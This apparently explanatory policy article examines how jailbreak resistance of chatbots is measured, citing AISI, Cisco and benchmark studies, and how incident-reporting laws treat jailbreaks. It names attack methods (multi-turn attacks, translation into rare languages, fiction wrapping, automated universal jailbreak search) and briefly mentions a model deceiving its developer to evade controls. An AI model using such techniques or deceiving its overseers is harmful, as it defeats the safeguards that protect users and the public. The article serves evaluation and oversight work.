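AISI's results show progress in some areas. Between two models released six months apart, the expert time needed to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse rose about 40-fold. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI researcher Davies describes an increase from ten minutes to seven hours, which fits that figure. Protection also varied by subject. Getting past safeguards took about five hours for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful content. A model's general ability explained only about a tenth of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). Davies attributes the gains to engineering work on safeguards, so a provider can't count on more capable models being safer.

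A criminal without AISI's help would probably need longer than AISI did, unless somebody else had already shared a working jailbreak. AISI had the exact wording of OpenAI's policies for GPT-5.6, could read the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations, and learned immediately how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. In earlier biology tests, OpenAI also turned off some of its enforcement and gave AISI versions of its models with some safeguards removed.

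OpenAI notes that its private red-teamers build up knowledge and techniques from one launch to the next. If testers take six hours to find a jailbreak on each of two successive models, the second model may be considerably harder to break, because they started with more experience. Automation further complicates comparisons based on testing time. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute introduced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Once software does much of the searching, computing cost may be a better measure of effort than expert hours.

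### Cisco's test of 15 models

AISI looks for the best attack it can find, while Cisco's researchers ran large sets of attacks and counted how many worked. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) tested 15 closed models: five from Anthropic, four from OpenAI, three from Amazon, one from Google, and xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast with its reasoning mode on and off. Each model received 2,006 single-message prompts and about 466 multi-turn attacks (6,986 in total), in which the attacker could adapt to the replies.

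| Model | Success with one message | Success over several messages |
|---|---|---|
| Nova 2 Lite (Amazon) | 34.05% | 7.89% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% |

The table includes the lowest and highest success rates for multi-turn attacks. Single-message attacks succeeded about equally often on Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, but multi-turn attacks succeeded more than twice as often on GPT-5.4, a difference that a buyer who looked only at single-message results would miss. Turning on Grok's reasoning mode halved its multi-turn rate, so an operator's choice of setting can matter as much as its choice of model.

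Attacks on Nova 2 Lite succeeded less often when the attacker could send several messages, even though such an attacker can always stop after one. On the same requests, extra messages should never lower the chance of success, so the two parts of the test probably used different attacks. If so, the gap between the columns reflects the choice of attacks as well as the number of messages, including for the models whose rates rose.

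Conley and Chang counted an attack as a success if it achieved the attacker's aim. They took these labels from Cisco's existing data without judging the replies again, and they don't report how often reviewers agreed. They chose many prompts because they were likely to work, so the rates don't estimate how often real attacks succeed. Results for single topics are very rough, since most are based on five attacks per model.

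Cisco also tested only the models, through the interface that software developers use. The test left out the filters, system prompts and account monitoring of products such as ChatGPT, and it predates Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra. Cisco sells AI security products, so it benefits when customers worry about these weaknesses, although its results also make some competitors' models look fairly strong.

Press coverage in July made the findings sound more specific. *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that Cisco researchers had got information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns. Its headline pairs this with a success rate of 88%. In Cisco's paper, 88% is the rate for one version of Grok across many kinds of request, rather than for questions about biological weapons, and the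 paper sets no limit of five turns. The report of the five-turn demonstration may well be accurate.

### The same attack can score 96% or 2.7%

Even two careful tests can give very different refusal rates. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of requests in its hacking jailbreak tests, but the same model refused only 5.8% of the biology prompts described earlier. The difference could come from the subject, the attacks or both.

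*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, published in October 2026, measured how much the method of testing matters. Its researchers ran eight types of attack on three small open models with 50 forbidden requests, and had three automated judges score the results. One type of attack translated the request into a language that appears rarely in training data, such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic:

| Judge | What counted as a success | Successes out of 150 | Rate |
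|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | No refusal phrase in the reply | 144 | 96.0% |
| Trained classifier | A risk score above 0.5 | 94 | 62.7% |
| Qwen3 language model | A specific, convincing answer | 4 | 2.7% |

The attack ranked first of the eight with the first two judges and last with the third. The researchers read the 50 final replies from one model and found that 31 had only translated the request back into English, which isn't a refusal but doesn't help anybody.

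Neither the trained classifier nor Qwen3 was consistently the stricter judge. The classifier counted far more successes than Qwen3 on translated requests, but it counted none for an attack that wraps the request in layers of fiction, where Qwen3 counted 56 out of 150. To find out which judge is right, people would have to label the replies independently, and the researchers didn't do that.

The number of tries can also change which attack ranks higher. On one model, repeatedly rewording a request succeeded 64% of the time and the fiction attack 32%, but the rewording attack could generate up to 25 replies and the fiction attack only one. When the researchers allowed both up to five, the fiction attack rose to 66% and rewording fell to 16%. They also reduced the number of separate searches the rewording attack could run, so the limit on replies may not explain the whole reversal.

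In another experiment, Llama 2 received the 50 requests with no jailbreak. It gave no harmful answers when each request was sent once. When each was sent 100 times, Qwen3 judged that half of the requests had produced at least one harmful answer, and a person's informal check put the figure at 42%. These are small, old models without a provider's classifiers, so the percentages don't carry over to ChatGPT or Claude. But testing each request only once can miss harmful answers from those chatbots too, because their answers also vary.

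### One try or ten

An example with invented numbers shows the effect. Suppose a test contains ten forbidden requests. Each try at eight of them has a 1% chance of success, and each try at the other two has a 20% chance. The system never changes, and the tries are independent.

| | Each hard request | Each easier request | Average for the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| One try | 1% | 20% | 4.8% |
| At least one success in ten tries | 9.6% | 89.3% | 25.5% |

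Two laboratories could correctly report different success rates for the same attack. One that tries each request once could report 4.8%, while one that allows ten tries and counts the share of requests that eventually work could report 25.5%. A third that allows ten tries but counts the share of replies that are harmful would get 4.8% again.

Nobody can reliably convert one figure into the other. Putting the average of 4.8% into the formula for repeated tries gives 1 − (1 − 0.048)^10, or about 39%, which is far too high. The formula assumes that all the requests are equally difficult, but most of the successes here come from two of them.

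Mistakes by the judge also add up over repeated tries. If a judge wrongly marks 2% of harmless replies as harmful, a perfectly secure system would appear to fail on 2% of requests with one try and on about 18% with ten.

A single safety report can use both kinds of count. In its multi-turn jailbreak tests for Astra, OpenAI counted the model as successful only if it avoided unsafe help in all n attempts. For indirect prompt injection, it reported an average success rate per query, which rose from 96.23% for the previous model to 99.79%. Failures fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, a large improvement, but if attempts were independent, an attacker with 100 tries would still have about a 19% chance of succeeding at least once.

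### What the law makes providers report

Tests show what an attacker could do. Several new laws require providers to tell a government about certain incidents that have already happened.

| Law | Who is covered | What must be reported | Deadline | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations | "Critical safety incidents" | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | January 1, 2026 |
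| New York, RAISE Act | Large developers of such models, with annual revenue above $500 million | "Critical safety incidents" | 72 hours | January 1, 2027 |
| EU, AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", normally those trained with more than 10^25 operations | "Serious incidents" | Without undue delay | August 2, 2025, with enforcement a year later |

The EU's voluntary code of practice specifies how many days "without undue delay" allows. A provider that follows the code has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious security breach such as the theft of a model, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm. The New York revenue threshold and deadline come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

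Illinois's SB 315, a similar law for large developers, takes effect at the start of 2027. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of these companies, beginning in 2028. Outsiders may eventually learn more from the audits than from the incident reports, since an auditor can examine safeguards before anything goes wrong.

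### Does a jailbreak count if nobody is hurt?

A jailbreak usually doesn't count as a critical safety incident under California's law, which lists four kinds. Three require actual harm: injury or death after someone steals or tampers with a model, injury or death after a developer loses control of one, and harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The fourth requires no injury, but it concerns a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls, not a user who tricks a chatbot into writing malware. New York's act, as amended in 2026, largely follows California's definitions.

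The EU's definition of a serious incident is broader, since it also includes serious damage to property or the environment and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. But a jailbreak that hasn't led to one of these harms, directly or indirectly, is generally not a serious incident, even if it works on every forbidden request. It could still matter under the code of practice, which expects providers to update their risk reports to the EU's AI Office when new evidence seriously undermines their claim that a model is safe enough.

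On this reading, none of these laws would have required OpenAI to report AISI's six-hour jailbreak as an incident, or Anthropic to report the Amazon finding. Anthropic has promised to tell the US government about significant jailbreaks, which is more than the incident laws require, but that promise applies only to Anthropic.

A reasonable argument for limiting reports to real harm is that people find minor jailbreaks constantly, and an office that received thousands of reports could overlook the important ones. But harm is often hard to trace. If someone uses a chatbot's advice in an attack months later, the provider may never learn of the connection. A company with weak monitoring could therefore report fewer incidents than a careful one. A compromise would be to require reports of universal jailbreaks that work on the most dangerous subjects, whether or not anyone has misused them.

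Reports to governments also don't automatically reach the public. California exempts them from its public records law, and the state's emergency office will publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027. The rules on testing also leave gaps. Conley and Chang point out that the US risk management framework and the EU's robustness rules for high-risk systems, which are due to apply from December 2027, call for adversarial testing but don't specify whether attacks should use one message or several.

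### Three numbers that providers don't publish

No major provider regularly publishes the number of jailbreak attempts per million messages to its live chatbot. The closest figures measure something else, such as how often a model gives forbidden replies. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations, had the new model rewrite the last reply in each, and used software to label the results. It predicted that about 8.6 in every 100,000 replies would break its harassment policy. That figure includes replies to people who weren't attempting a jailbreak, and it leaves out attempts that failed.

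The exercise does show that a provider can estimate how often rare events occur from a random sample of its traffic. When OpenAI checked the method on an existing model, the typical estimate was within a factor of about 1.2 of the real rate. The sample included only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. This respects users' choices, but serious attackers may be more likely to opt out.

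OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6's monitoring system flagged 94.8% of high-risk biology examples and 80.6% of high-risk hacking examples in a test set. Staff had filled the set with difficult cases, some real and some synthetic. On live traffic, the system might miss a smaller share of ordinary attacks, or a much larger share of attacks of a kind that nobody thought to include.

Even the provider has difficulty measuring how often attacks get past its classifier in live traffic. If one message in 10,000 is hostile and the classifier misses 5% of those, one message in 200,000 is a missed attack. A team that read a million unflagged messages at random would expect to find about five. It could find more by concentrating on messages that the classifier almost flagged, but would then have to adjust its estimate for the uneven sampling. It could also send known attacks from test accounts and count how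 many get through, but this wouldn't measure how often unknown methods succeed.

**Time from first use to detection and repair.** Suppose an attacker first uses an exploit on March 1, the provider notices it on March 20, and staff fix it on March 22. The provider can truthfully say that it responded in two days, although the exploit worked for three weeks. Sangfor's figure of 16 to 24 hours also leaves out the time before detection. Providers that delete conversations quickly may be unable to calculate the full time. If a provider deletes unflagged conversations after 30 days and discovers an exploit 45 days after its first use, it may have no record of the first two weeks.

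### Secrecy and audits

Providers have good security reasons for withholding some of this. Attackers could use a table of miss rates by subject to decide where to concentrate, and a typical repair time to estimate how long an attack will keep working. Exact thresholds and policy wording would help them even more, which is why OpenAI gives these only to trusted testers.

The argument for secrecy is weaker for broad totals. Knowing that a chatbot received 200 jailbreak attempts per million messages last year doesn't help anyone write a better jailbreak. Attackers can also estimate their own success rate by trying, while customers and regulators can't, so keeping overall rates secret may withhold more from the public than from attackers.

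Privacy is a more serious obstacle to measuring the miss rate. To find attacks that a classifier missed, someone has to read conversations that were never flagged, and nearly all of them will be innocent. Some business customers don't let the provider's staff read their conversations. A provider could sample only from users who have agreed, or have software remove personal details first, but either would make the estimate less accurate.

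Commercial incentives also matter, because a provider that monitors well may look less safe than a competitor that hardly checks. Voluntary figures would therefore be hard to trust unless companies used the same definitions and someone independent checked the results.

OpenAI says its safeguards against hacking for GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models, and acknowledges that they also get in the way of harmless users. Outsiders can't tell how much of the increase is real attacks. An auditor could examine a random sample of the blocked requests in confidence and publish the share that were hostile, without revealing any prompts, customers or blocking thresholds.

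The same auditor could send test attacks without warning and record how long the provider takes to notice them. Annual totals, published after a delay and split into a few broad subjects, would reveal little that an attacker could use. Illinois will have independent auditors inside these companies from 2028, but outsiders will learn these figures only if the auditors measure them and can publish the results.
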